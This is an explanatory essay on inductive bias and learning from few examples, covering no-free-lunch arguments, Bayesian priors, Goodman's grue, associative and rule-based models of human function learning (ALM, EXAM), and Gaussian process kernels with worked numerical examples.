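# Inductive biases and learning from few examples in people and machines

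## Why a few examples do not determine what comes next

Inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learner favour one solution over another that fits the data equally well. The term comes from machine learning, the part of computer science that builds programs which improve with examples, and psychologists now apply it to people too. In both fields, the examples alone do not determine the answer to a new case. A patient who has noticed how three doses of a drug affect her sleep has to guess the effect of a fourth, and a program trained on a thousand labelled photographs has to label the next one.

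Some learners nonetheless do well after very few examples. Sample efficiency is how well a learner performs for a given number of examples. Much of the interest in inductive bias comes from researchers hoping to explain why people need so few examples and to build machines that need fewer.

The argument is easiest to follow for functions, which are rules that assign exactly one output to every input, as a price list assigns a price to each item. A number sequence is also a function, whose input is a position in the sequence and whose output is the number at that position.

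Take the sequence 9, 15, 21. Most people would continue it with 27. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, a study of how people extend curves, point out that some other hypothesis will fit the same three numbers and give 149.5. Here is a pair of rules that does it:

- f(n) = 3 + 6n
- g(n) = 3 + 6n + (245/12)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

The last term of g is zero at n = 1, 2 and 3, so both rules produce 9, 15 and 21. At n = 4 that term equals 122.5, and g gives 149.5. Replacing 245/12 with another constant can make the fourth number anything. A fourth example would not determine the rule either, because a rule whose last term has an additional factor of (n − 4) can fit all four numbers in the same way.

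Predicting the fourth number is extrapolation, or predicting outside the range of inputs seen so far. Interpolation is predicting inside that range, and the examples do not determine the answer there either. Halfway between the second and third positions, at n = 2.5, f gives 18 and g gives about 10.3, though the two rules differ less there than at n = 4. Wilson and colleagues asked their participants to extrapolate because extrapolation gives more information about a learner's biases.

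### Counting the functions that fit

A short counting argument proves that the problem is not specific to polynomials. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, present this argument as a simple form of the no-free-lunch theorems, which are results about what learning from data alone cannot guarantee.

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs. A function assigns one of the k outputs to each input independently, so there are kⁿ functions in all. Now suppose a learner sees the correct output at m of the inputs, with m smaller than n. These observations fix the function at those m inputs and put no constraint on the other n − m, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. Requiring a particular output at one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs unconstrained, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions give that output. This number is the same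 for every output, so each possible answer at an unseen input has an equal share, 1/k, of the functions that fit the data.

One can check this by hand for functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 2⁴ = 16 such functions, and a string of four digits describes each: 1101 is the function with f(1) = 1, f(2) = 1, f(3) = 0 and f(4) = 1. Suppose a learner observes f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 1. Four functions fit these observations: 1111, 1110, 1101 and 1100. Two of them have f(3) = 1 and two have f(3) = 0, and the values of f(4) are split the same way. If the learner then observes f(3) = 1, only 1111 and 1110 still fit, and they have different values for f(4).

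Ebtekar and colleagues consider functions from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, with the observations f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and for each of the 19 possible values at input 0, about 15 quintillion of them give that value. For example, f(x) = x gives 0 at input 0, while a cubic that also fits, in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, gives 9.

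The straight line and the cubic both belong to small families of rules. This arithmetic has 361 straight lines, and it also has 361 cubics that share the rival rule's first two terms and differ only in the rest. So although a small family is less likely to fit three points by luck, that does not favor the straight line. The second family looks rigged because someone built it after seeing the data. But without a prior preference for straight lines, neither family has an advantage, since each does well if it contains the true rule and badly if the other family does.

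The same count applies to learners as to functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who guesses each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible guessing strategies. Each strategy makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. So "guess what happened yesterday" has the same overall record across the eight histories as "guess the opposite of yesterday".

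*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gives the best-known general version of this argument. For any two learning algorithms, there are as many possible truths on which the first beats the second as the other way round. The result applies to inputs outside the training examples, with each answer scored as right or wrong. It holds even when comparing cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that best predicts held-back examples, with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the worst.

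### What a prior adds

To get from four surviving functions to a prediction, a learner has to weight them. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs such weighting, needs two ingredients. The prior, P(f), is the probability the learner gives to each function f before seeing any data. The likelihood, P(D | f), is the probability of the observed data D if f is the true function. The rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each function after the data:

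P(f | D) = P(D | f) × P(f) / P(D)

The denominator P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all functions, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. When observations are free of error, the likelihood is 1 for a function that fits and 0 for one that does not. Bayes' rule then amounts to crossing out the functions that fail and scaling up the rest, which keep their prior proportions. *Any preference among the survivors was already there.*

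A uniform prior gives each of the 16 functions a probability of 1/16. After the learner sees that f(1) = f(2) = 1, the four functions consistent with these values each have a probability of 1/4. The probability that f(3) = 1 is then 1/2, the same as before the learner had seen any examples.

A learner who suspects that the output may not depend on the input could give the two constant functions, 0000 and 1111, a prior probability of 1/4 each and spread the remaining 1/2 evenly over all 16 functions, including those two. Each constant function then has a total of 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32, and each of the other 14 has 1/32. With this prior, the same two observations lead to a different prediction.

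| Surviving function | Uniform prior | Posterior | Prior favouring constants | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/12 |
| 1110 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/12 |
| 1101 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/12 |
| 1100 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/12 |
| Probability that f(3) = 1 | | 1/2 | | 5/6 |

The first two rows have a 1 in third place, so the probability of a 1 there is 9/12 + 1/12 = 5/6. If every example is a 1, this learner's probability that the next will also be a 1 rises from 1/2 before any data to 3/4, then 5/6, then 9/10. The learner with the uniform prior stays at 1/2 throughout. Both saw the same examples and applied Bayes' rule correctly, so the difference in sample efficiency comes entirely from the prior.

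We can also get 5/6 by giving equal prior odds to two models, "the function is constant" and "anything goes", and this calculation shows why the data favor the more restrictive one. The first model gives the observations f(1) = f(2) = 1 a probability of 1/2. The second gives them 1/4, because it spreads its probability over more possible data. Statisticians call the probability a model gives the data, averaged over the model's prior, the marginal likelihood. The odds become two to one for "constant", which gives 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Wilson and colleagues report the same effect for 9, 15, 21, where marginal likelihood makes 27 millions of times more probable than 149.5 even when the two hypotheses start at equal odds. That figure still depends on the prior each hypothesis places on its own parameters.

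### Possible and probable

Support is the set of solutions a learner treats as possible before seeing data, which for a Bayesian means those with a prior above zero. A learner with the wrong support fails differently from one with the wrong inductive bias. The two are easy to confuse because ruling a solution out is the most extreme way of disfavouring it.

A third learner puts half its prior on 0000, half on 1111, and none on any other function. After a single observation, f(1) = 1, it is certain that every other output is 1. If the true function is constant, no learner could be more sample-efficient. But if the second observation is f(2) = 0, both constant functions are ruled out. Every other function had a prior probability of zero, so P(D) is also zero and Bayes' rule does not define a posterior. The learner that put only half its prior on the constant functions rules them out too, but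 it still has the four functions of the form 10––. It weights these equally, so it gives probability 1/2 to a 1 at each remaining input.

If the data can contain errors, the failure is harder to notice and arguably worse. Suppose the truth is 1110, each observation has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and the learner can look at every input as often as it likes. The constants-only learner will treat the zeros at input 4 as errors and become increasingly confident in 1111. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook that applies the methods of theoretical physics to neural networks, describes a hypothesis with an ill-suited bias as leading to "an absurdly stubborn set of beliefs", a phrase that also fits this learner.

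Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe two ways a model can go wrong. A model whose support is too narrow settles on a false solution, as a straight-line model must when the truth is curved. If the support is wide but the probability is spread too evenly, the model contains the truth but fails to converge on it. The uniform prior over 16 functions is a pure case of the second problem. It rules out no function, but after any number of examples, both values are still equally likely for every unseen output.

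Wilson, Dann and colleagues argued in 2015 that what a model can discover and how it extrapolates depend on its support, meaning which solutions are possible before it sees any data, and its inductive biases, meaning which of those solutions are likely. This is close to a theorem for an exact Bayesian learner, because the prior contains both and the data determine the rest. For a person or a neural network, it is a useful modelling assumption. They used Gaussian processes, a family of priors over curves, to estimate human participants' biases from the curves the participants drew.

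In practice, then, it is better to keep support wide and put the preference in the weighting. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a restriction. Wilson's running example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty on each squared coefficient that grows by a factor γ with every power of x. For the two rules that fit 9, 15, 21, with γ = 2, the penalty is 81 for f and about 184,000 for g. The learner can still represent g, and enough data could lead it to g, but three numbers should not. Wilson found that a penalised polynomial of order 15 matched or beat plain polynomials of order 2 and order 15 on three problems of differing complexity, across a range of sample sizes. A restriction that is exactly true still has an advantage in principle, as the constants-only learner showed after one example. Wilson argues that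 this advantage is often negligible in practice, and that a restriction does a lot of harm when it is only roughly true.

### Hume, Goodman and Mitchell

Hume described this problem in 1748 in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. He observed that we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Likewise, the fact that bread has nourished us before does not logically imply that other bread will do so again. Hume argued that experience cannot justify the prediction either, because whenever we argue from experience we already assume that the future will resemble the past, and using experience to support that assumption is circular. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the no-free-lunch theorems correspond only to the first half of this argument. The theorems limit what one can prove about a learning method without assumptions about the world, while full scepticism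 also requires the charge of circularity.

Even if we grant Hume's principle that the future will resemble the past, past examples do not determine what comes next. Goodman (1983) showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, a book that grew out of lectures from 1953. Call an object "grue" if it is green and was examined before a certain time t, or if it is blue and was not. Suppose every emerald examined so far, all before t, has been green. Then every one has also been grue. The first emerald examined after t will be green if the greenness continues, but blue if the grueness does. Goodman wrote that we can find regularities anywhere.

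We can show this exactly with the 16 functions by swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 at inputs 3 and 4. The function 1100 then becomes the constant 1111. Suppose a second learner uses the new labels and puts the extra half of the prior on the functions that are constant in them. After f(1) = f(2) = 1, this learner gives f(3) = 1, in the original labels, a probability of 1/6, where the first learner gave it 5/6. Both learners expect the output to stay the same, each in their own labels. Goodman held that the difference between good and bad regularities lies in how people have actually described the world and made predictions about it, which places the bias in the history of a language.

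The computer scientist Tom Mitchell brought the issue into machine learning in 1980. He considered a program that keeps every rule that fits its examples and lets those rules vote on new cases. If the program admits all possible rules, the vote on each unseen case is a tie, which is the count above with k = 2. To go beyond its examples, the program needs some basis other than fit for choosing between rules. Mitchell called this basis bias. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the idea from Hume through Mitchell to Wolpert, and summarizes the modern results as showing that learning without bias is futile.

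### Why learning is still possible

The theorems give every function equal weight, but in the world some functions may be more likely than others. So it does not follow, as people sometimes conclude, that no learning method is better than any other or that learning from examples cannot work.

Indeed, the equal weighting assumes the conclusion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw here on an analysis from 1995 by Rao and colleagues, who noted that a world in which every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely is by definition a random world, where nothing seen bears on anything unseen. That all methods tie in such a world should surprise nobody. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the complementary point that, given some general bias towards structured environments and a rule of choosing the simplest theory that fits, one can prove that learning from examples works.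 (Solomonoff induction, which weights hypotheses by the length of the computer program that produces them, is the most general attempt at such a rule.)

A prior can be uniform over different things, and the choice changes its predictions. Instead of giving equal weight to the 16 functions, we could give equal weight to the five possible totals of ones, from none to four, and divide each total's share equally among the functions with that total. This prior looks just as impartial, but after f(1) = f(2) = 1 it gives f(3) = 1 a probability of 3/4 instead of 1/2. A uniform prior over endless sequences of zeros and ones also makes a strong assumption about the world because, as the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has pointed out, it assigns probability 1 to the sequence being one that no computer program could generate.

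Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers one algorithm must give a reason to think the world suits it, since for every weighting of the possibilities that favours algorithm A there is another that favours B. He made clear in the 1996 paper that he was not claiming that methods perform equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert is the one who must give a reason, because his equivalence claim depends on a uniform weighting that nobody has justified. They seem right about this. A weaker claim, which they endorse, holds without that weighting: for any method that uses only data, there is some situation where it does badly and another method does well.

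They add that many standard methods take in more than data. A Bayesian algorithm, for example, needs a prior, and we can prove results about how well it uses that prior. Whether the prior suits the problem is a separate question, which depends on facts about that problem rather than a general principle that nature is uniform. This narrows the question enough for evidence to bear on it, but it does not fully escape Hume's problem of induction, because each local assumption still needs its own support. A learner might hope to get its prior from earlier problems, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies to that learner too if it starts with no bias.

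In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tuned a few internal functions of the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, to one task at a time. The design tuned to adding four-digit numbers learned that task two to three times faster than the standard transformer. Few of the gains from tuning on one small algorithmic task carried over to others, and many of the tuned designs did worse on those other tasks than the standard transformer. Tuning on English text or computer code brought smaller improvements, but they transferred much better from one dataset to another.

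## People as associative learners

Psychologists measure people's inductive biases most directly through function learning, which means learning from examples how one continuous quantity depends on another. An anaesthetist does this when she learns how pain relief varies with the dose. In a typical experiment, the participant sees an input, such as the length of a bar, predicts the output, and then sees the correct answer. After many trials, the experimenter presents new inputs and stops giving answers. The earlier examples don't determine the outputs for these new inputs, so the participant's responses reflect their inductive biases.

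There are two traditional accounts of what people do in this task. On the rule account, they work out something like an equation and apply it to new inputs. On the associative account, they link inputs to outputs and respond to a new input based on its similarity to old ones. The associative account came later and is easiest to understand as a reply to the rule account.

### The rule accounts

Carroll (1963), in *Functional Learning*, proposed that a learner starts with a general formula that has adjustable numbers in it, and that learning consists of setting those numbers. In the version Carroll tested, the formula is a weighted sum of simpler functions. If these are the powers of x, the formula is a polynomial, and the learner has to find the weights b₀ to bₚ:

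y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² + … + bₚxᵖ

*Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) describes an experiment by Carroll. Participants saw a V-shaped mark somewhere along a narrow rectangle and responded by marking a point on a line below it. The V had 26 possible positions, and participants practised on 15 of them. For three groups, the correct response was a linear or quadratic function of the V's position. For three others, the pairings were random. People learned the continuous functions better than the random pairings, and they interpolated and extrapolated at the 11 positions they had not practised. Even the groups with random pairings gave responses that varied smoothly with the position of the V. This smoothness must have come from the participants, because the pairings they practised on had none.

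Carroll contrasted the rule account with an extreme form of associative learning, in which people store each pair and answer a new input with the output of the most similar stored input. Carroll's participants produced new answers, which someone who has abstracted a rule can do. This counts against the extreme form, in which people can only repeat old answers.

In 1974 the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer proposed that people carry a ranked set of hypotheses about how quantities are related, and try the stronger ones first. According to Holzworth's summary, Brehmer ran five experiments with 140 students and found that an increasing straight line came to mind more readily than a decreasing one, and a curve that changes direction came last. Students learned the higher-ranked relationships faster, and the hypotheses they reported testing followed the same order.

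In *Induction of Continuous Stimulus-Response Relations*, Koh and Meyer (1989) asked students to press a key twice, with a delay that depended on the gap between two bars on a screen. The students practised on eight gaps over five sessions and also responded, without feedback, to four others. When the correct delay was a power function of the gap (a constant times the gap raised to a fixed power), their responses were close to correct from the first session. When it was a logarithmic function, or a straight line that didn't pass through the origin, their early responses were biased towards a power function, and the bias shrank with practice.

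To explain this, Koh and Meyer suggested that people fit a polynomial to the logarithms of the two quantities. Their model minimises a weighted sum of the polynomial's curvature and its squared error, with more weight on curvature early in learning. A power function is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so it has no curvature there and the model favours it. This is a soft inductive bias in Wilson's sense, since enough data can overcome it.

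The students did as well on the four new gaps as on the practised ones, and Koh and Meyer took this as evidence against explanations based on stored examples. The result does rule out a learner who copies the nearest stored answer. In the first experiment, such a learner would have given an 18.3 mm gap the 512-millisecond delay of the nearest practised gap, 8 mm, when the correct delay was 671 milliseconds. But all four new gaps lay between practised ones, where a learner who blended several stored answers could do much better.

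### The Associative Learning Model

Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues objected in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs* that the rule accounts did not explain how learning happens. Brehmer, for example, never specified how a learner rejects a hypothesis or chooses the numbers to test it with. Busemeyer and colleagues' Associative Learning Model (ALM) specifies every step. They wanted one mechanism to explain how people learn both categories and functions, so they extended a successful model of category learning.

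ALM is a small neural network. Each input node stands for one possible input xᵢ, each output node stands for one possible output yⱼ, and a link of adjustable strength wⱼᵢ runs from every input node to every output node. A trial has four steps:

1. The input x activates each input node according to its distance from x, by the formula aᵢ(x) = exp(−γ(x − xᵢ)²). This is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, function. A large γ makes the bell narrow, so that only the nearest nodes respond.
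2. Activation passes along the links, and each output node adds up what it receives: oⱼ(x) = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ aᵢ(x).
3. An output node's share of the total activation is the probability that the network gives that output. Its average response is therefore m(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ oⱼ(x) / Σₖ oₖ(x).
4. The correct answer z appears and sets a target for each output node, fⱼ(z) = exp(−γ(z − yⱼ)²). Each link then changes by α[fⱼ(z) − oⱼ(x)] aᵢ(x), where α is the learning rate.

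The links change a lot when the network's answer is far off and stop changing when it is right. Because an input of 50 also activates the nodes at 49 and 51, what the network learns about 50 affects its responses to nearby inputs.

A simplified version with only two stored pairs shows how the network responds to new inputs. Suppose it has linked 60 to 162 and 70 to 184, both of which lie on the line y = 2.2x + 30. The links are equally strong and γ is 0.03. At 65, the two input nodes are equally active, so the average response is 173, halfway between 162 and 184, which matches the line exactly. At 90, both nodes are barely active, but the third step depends only on their relative activation, and the node at 70 is about three million times as active as the node at 60. The response is therefore 184, although the line gives 228. Changing γ would not help, because no weighted average of 162 and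 184 can be larger than 184.

The full model can produce outputs slightly larger than the largest in its training, because it generalises across outputs as well as inputs. Further out, its responses depend on the links it had before training. When Busemeyer and colleagues gave the network starting links that encode y = x, its responses fell back towards that line outside the training range.

ALM has two sources of inductive bias. The width of the bell favours smooth functions, and the starting links favour whatever function they encode. Busemeyer and colleagues could use these biases to explain several findings that psychologists had taken as evidence for rules.

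Carroll had argued that association could not explain why people learn continuous functions faster than random pairings. Busemeyer and colleagues trained ALM on the pairs from Carroll's experiment. Its average error was 0.03 for the straight line and 0.21 for random pairings of the same values, and 0.13 for the quadratic and 0.29 for random pairings of its values. If the bell-shaped activation around each input is wide enough, each trial also shifts the responses to neighbouring inputs in the same direction, which reduces error when those inputs have similar outputs and increases it otherwise. With a very narrow bell the difference disappears, so Carroll's argument holds only for learners who do not generalise.

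People also learn difficult functions better when the inputs arrive in increasing order. ALM shows the same effect without testing hypotheses, so the effect need not mean that people are testing them. The model's average error on a quadratic function was 0.031 with ordered inputs and 0.044 with shuffled ones. Human errors on curves also fit the model. People answer too low where a curve bends downwards and too high where it bends upwards, as one would expect if they were averaging over neighbouring points.

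Busemeyer and colleagues used the same learning rate and bell width for all these simulations, which makes the results more impressive, but they changed the starting links. The simulation of Carroll's experiment began with no prior knowledge. To explain why people learn increasing lines faster than decreasing ones, they had to start the network at y = x. That starting point failed to reproduce the order of difficulty people showed across five increasing functions, so they replaced it with a line fitted to the range of the data. Some of ALM's success therefore comes from a prior that its designers put in by hand.

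### Adding a straight line

To address the remaining problem of extrapolation, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, proposed the Extrapolation-Association Model (EXAM), which forms links in the same way as ALM but generates responses differently. They took the idea from a 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria, in which people forecasting exponentially growing pollution extended it in roughly a straight line.

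In EXAM, a new input x calls up one of the training inputs, xᵢ, and similar ones are more likely to come up. The model retrieves the response it has learned for xᵢ and the responses for the training inputs on either side. It uses the two neighbours to work out a slope and then moves along that slope from xᵢ to x:

response = m(xᵢ) + (x − xᵢ) × [m(xᵢ₊₁) − m(xᵢ₋₁)] / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)

At the edge of the training range, xᵢ has only one neighbour, so xᵢ itself replaces the missing one. With the two earlier pairs, the slope is (184 − 162)/(70 − 60) = 2.2, and the response at 90 is 184 + 20 × 2.2 = 228.

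The learner doesn't store this straight line but works it out when a new input requires it, and the slope depends on which training input the learner recalls. EXAM's predictions can therefore follow a curve within the training range and continue in a straight line beyond each end.

### The extrapolation experiment

DeLosh and colleagues tested these models against the behaviour of 108 students at Purdue University. Each student learned how the amount of an unnamed substance affects a person's level of arousal. One bar on the screen showed the amount, on a scale from 0 to 100. The student filled in a second bar, on a scale from 0 to 250, to predict the arousal, and a third bar then showed the correct level. Each student learned one of three functions:

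- a straight line, y = 2.2x + 30
- an exponential curve that rises ever more slowly towards 200
- a quadratic, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, which rises to a peak at 50 and then falls

All the training inputs lay between 30 and 70. A third of the students saw 8 different inputs 25 times each, a third saw 20 inputs 10 times each, and a third saw 50 inputs 4 times each, so everyone had 200 training trials. Each of the nine combinations of function and number of inputs had 12 students. After a one-minute break, the students did 45 transfer trials without feedback, all at inputs they had not seen, with 15 inside the training range, 15 below it and 15 above it. The initial instructions had not mentioned these trials.

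The number of inputs had no reliable effect on training or on transfer. DeLosh and colleagues varied it because people usually take longer to memorise a long list than a short one, so 50 inputs should have been harder than 8 if the students were storing pairs. A long list might also have encouraged them to find a rule, and so improved their extrapolation.

This is weaker evidence against stored pairs than it looks. The inputs in a longer list were also closer together, so learning one could help students with its neighbours, and DeLosh and colleagues suggest that this made up for fewer repetitions. List length did matter for the straight line among the six most accurate students in each condition, whose average error was 1.9 with 8 inputs and 5.2 with 50.

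By the end of training, the average error was 2.4 units on the 250-unit scale. At new inputs inside the training range, it was only slightly higher, at 3.2. Outside that range, the students gave responses well beyond the outputs they had seen, generally in the right direction, but made systematic errors. Their average responses were too low at both ends of the straight line and too high at both ends of the exponential and the quadratic.

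The accounts' predictions can be compared at an input of 90. For the straight line, the true value there is 228, and the largest output in training was 184. For the quadratic, the true value is about 77. At 70, where training stopped, the quadratic is about 177 and falling by 3⅓ units per unit of input, so continuing in a straight line from there to 90 gives 110.

| | Straight line at 90 | Quadratic at 90 | Quadratic at 99 |
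|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 228 | 77 | 10 |
| Output at the edge of training | 184 | 177 | 177 |
| Straight line continued from the edge | 228 | 110 | 80 |
| Students' average | between 184 and 228 | between 77 and 177 | 81 (those who extrapolated at both ends) |

On the quadratic, the students' average at the upper extreme was almost exactly what a straight line gives. The curve is symmetrical, so at the lower extreme, an input of 1, the true value is again 10 and a straight line again gives 80. The students averaged about 63 there, which is somewhat below the straight line's value but still much closer to it than to the true value.

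But these averages hide large individual differences. Of the 36 students who learned the quadratic, 29 extrapolated at both ends, and some of them followed the true curve closely. An average of 81 could therefore come from a mix of people whose answers curve and people whose answers flatten out, with few whose answers follow a straight line. Another five extrapolated only at the lower end. The remaining two did not extrapolate and repeated outputs from training in flat runs, much as Carroll's extreme associative learner would. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues, in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, later treated such differences as a stable tendency to learn either examples or rules.

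The straight-line group is a problem for the rule accounts, because students who had worked out that y = 2.2x + 30 should have been as accurate at 90 as at 60. It is also awkward for EXAM, because continuing a straight line from the edge should give the correct answer. DeLosh and colleagues attribute the shortfall to how the network learns. Its responses start at zero and rise during training. An input at the edge of the training range has neighbours on only one side to help it, so the network learns its output more slowly, and the response is still slightly too low when training ends. This makes the slope too shallow at the upper edge and too steep at the lower edge, so the extrapolated answers are too low in both directions.

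I would not put much weight on that explanation, because when DeLosh and colleagues gave all three functions the same learning rate and bell width, EXAM produced a perfectly straight line and the shortfall disappeared.

EXAM also fitted the lower end of the straight line less well than the upper end, perhaps because of another bias. Gorman, who has applied both models to more recent data, cites evidence that people's answers are biased towards the origin, where both quantities are zero. The line y = 2.2x + 30 passes 30 units above the origin, so this bias would lower answers at low inputs, but it would not explain why answers fall short at high ones.

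### How the models compared

DeLosh and colleagues set each model's parameters using only the last 50 training trials, then compared its predictions with the students' transfer responses. They tested ALM, EXAM, a polynomial rule model based on Carroll and Brehmer, and a version of Koh and Meyer's logarithmic model. All four came within 1.2 units of the students' average responses in training, so the training data could not distinguish between them. The models differed outside the range of the examples, as did the rules that fit 9, 15, 21.

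The polynomial model continued the straight line and the quadratic perfectly, but the students did not. Some of the logarithmic model's errors were in the wrong direction, since it went above the straight line at the upper end, where the students fell below it. ALM stayed too close to the training outputs, and varying the bell width between γ = 0.003 and γ = 3 made little difference. EXAM came closest to the students' overall pattern of answering too high on the curves and too low on the line.

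DeLosh and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether the instructions had encouraged students to look for a relationship. They told 24 new students to learn only the individual pairs, and changed the story to one about a plant hormone and plant height. The students extrapolated a quadratic in nearly the same way as before. Later, McDaniel and Busemeyer (2005), in *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation*, gave the rule models proper learning mechanisms, and EXAM still did best.

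EXAM's success only partly supports the associative account, because the model needs a rule to produce its answers. Busemeyer and colleagues concede that the rule theorists' criticism was partly right. EXAM still supports the claim that people can store associations during training and leave any abstraction until they need it.

Two findings in Byun's (1995) *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* are harder to explain with ALM and EXAM. People tended to fall back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well. ALM's starting links produce something like this effect, but EXAM largely does not, because it calculates its slope from the outputs learned in training. Byun also found evidence that people change hypotheses abruptly from one trial to the next, whereas the links in both models change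 by small corrections.

EXAM also does not explain why people favour straight lines. DeLosh and colleagues built that preference into the response rule because earlier participants had shown it. In *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes*, Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues instead express such preferences as a prior over functions. They show that learning a rule and generalising by similarity can be two descriptions of the same calculation.

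## People as Bayesian learners with a prior over functions

The associative models describe steps a learner might go through. Researchers taking the Bayesian approach instead work out the best solution to the learner's problem under stated assumptions, then check whether people's answers resemble it. The psychologist John Anderson named this approach rational analysis. In *A rational model of function learning*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) stress that it makes no claim about mental processes. People might go through something like the steps of EXAM and still come close to the best answer.

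In function learning, the learner has seen inputs x₁ to xₙ with outputs y₁ to yₙ, perhaps with some random error in the outputs, and has to predict the output at a new input x\*. Bayes' rule turns a prior over functions into a posterior, as it did for the 16 functions on four inputs, except that there are now infinitely many functions. The learner then averages the functions' values at x\*, weighting each function by its posterior probability:

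E[f(x\*) | D] = ∫ f(x\*) p(f | D) df

*Regression* (2006), a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, explains that this average is the best single answer if the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size. If the penalty grows in proportion to the error's size, the median is best. The average and the median are the same for a bell-shaped posterior.

### Gaussian processes

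A learner can work with a prior over infinitely many functions because it only needs their values at a finite number of inputs, the ones in the examples and the ones to predict. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. This distribution is specified by a mean for each value and a covariance for each pair. The mean is usually set to zero, and a function k(x, x′), called the kernel, gives the covariances.

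Two kernels will serve as examples:

- the linear kernel, k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′
- the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), or "smooth kernel" for short

The number ℓ is the length-scale. When ℓ = 1, the outputs at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 if the inputs are 1 apart and 0.01 if they are 3 apart. Schulz (2018), in *Précis for "Towards a unifying theory of generalization"*, compares the length-scale to the psychologist Roger Shepard's gradient of generalisation, which describes how quickly a learned response weakens as a stimulus becomes less like the original.

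With one exact example, (x₁, y₁), the prediction follows from the textbook rule for two jointly Gaussian quantities:

- mean = y₁ × k(x\*, x₁) / k(x₁, x₁)
- variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k(x\*, x₁)² / k(x₁, x₁)

Suppose a learner with the linear kernel sees the point (1, 1) and has to predict the output at 2. Since k(1, 1) = 2, k(2, 1) = 3 and k(2, 2) = 5, the prediction has mean 1.5 and variance 5 − 9/2 = 0.5.

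For n examples, let K be the n × n table of kernel values between the training inputs, **k**\* the list of kernel values between x\* and each training input, **y** the list of observed outputs, and σ² the variance of the errors in them. Then:

- mean = **k**\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **y**
- variance = k(x\*, x\*) − **k**\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **k**\*

Here I is the identity matrix, so σ²I adds the error variance to the diagonal of K. The outputs appear only in the formula for the mean, so for a given kernel the learner's uncertainty depends on the examples' inputs but not on their outputs.

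### Two examples, two predictions

Suppose a learner sees two exact examples, (1, 1) and (2, 2), and predicts the output at 10. For the linear kernel, K has rows (2, 3) and (3, 5), and its inverse has rows (5, −3) and (−3, 2). Multiplying the inverse by the outputs gives weights of −1 for the first example and 1 for the second. The kernel values between 10 and the two training inputs are 11 and 21, so the mean is −11 + 21 = 10. The variance is 101 − 101 = 0, because only one straight line passes through both points.

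For the smooth kernel with ℓ = 1, the weights are −0.34 and 2.20. But the kernel values between 10 and the training inputs are e⁻⁴⁰·⁵ and e⁻³², so the mean at 10 is zero to thirteen decimal places, and the learner's prediction there is almost exactly what it was before it saw any data.

| New input | Linear kernel | Smooth kernel (± one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 ± 0.17 |
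| 3 | 3 | 1.29 ± 0.74 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00 ± 1.00 |

The kernels nearly agree between the examples and differ completely far outside them.

### Rules and similarity as two views of one solution

The linear kernel looks like an odd measure of similarity. It comes from a learner who has never heard of kernels and simply fits straight lines. Suppose this learner believes that f(x) = b₀ + b₁x, and gives the intercept b₀ and the slope b₁ independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of the outputs at x and x′ is then

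E[(b₀ + b₁x)(b₀ + b₁x′)] = E[b₀²] + (x + x′)E[b₀b₁] + xx′E[b₁²] = 1 + xx′

The middle term vanishes because the two priors are independent with mean zero. Weighted sums of Gaussian quantities are Gaussian, so this prior over lines is the Gaussian process with the linear kernel. Someone who fits a line finds that b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 1 and answers 10, and someone who uses the kernel gets the same answer without computing a slope.

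The same argument works for any set of basis functions φ₁ to φₘ, the functions that a learner adds up with adjustable weights. If the weight on φᵢ has prior variance vᵢ, the matching kernel is Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′). Carroll's polynomials are the case where the basis functions are powers of x. Statisticians call this Bayesian linear regression because the prediction is linear in the weights, even when the basis functions are curved.

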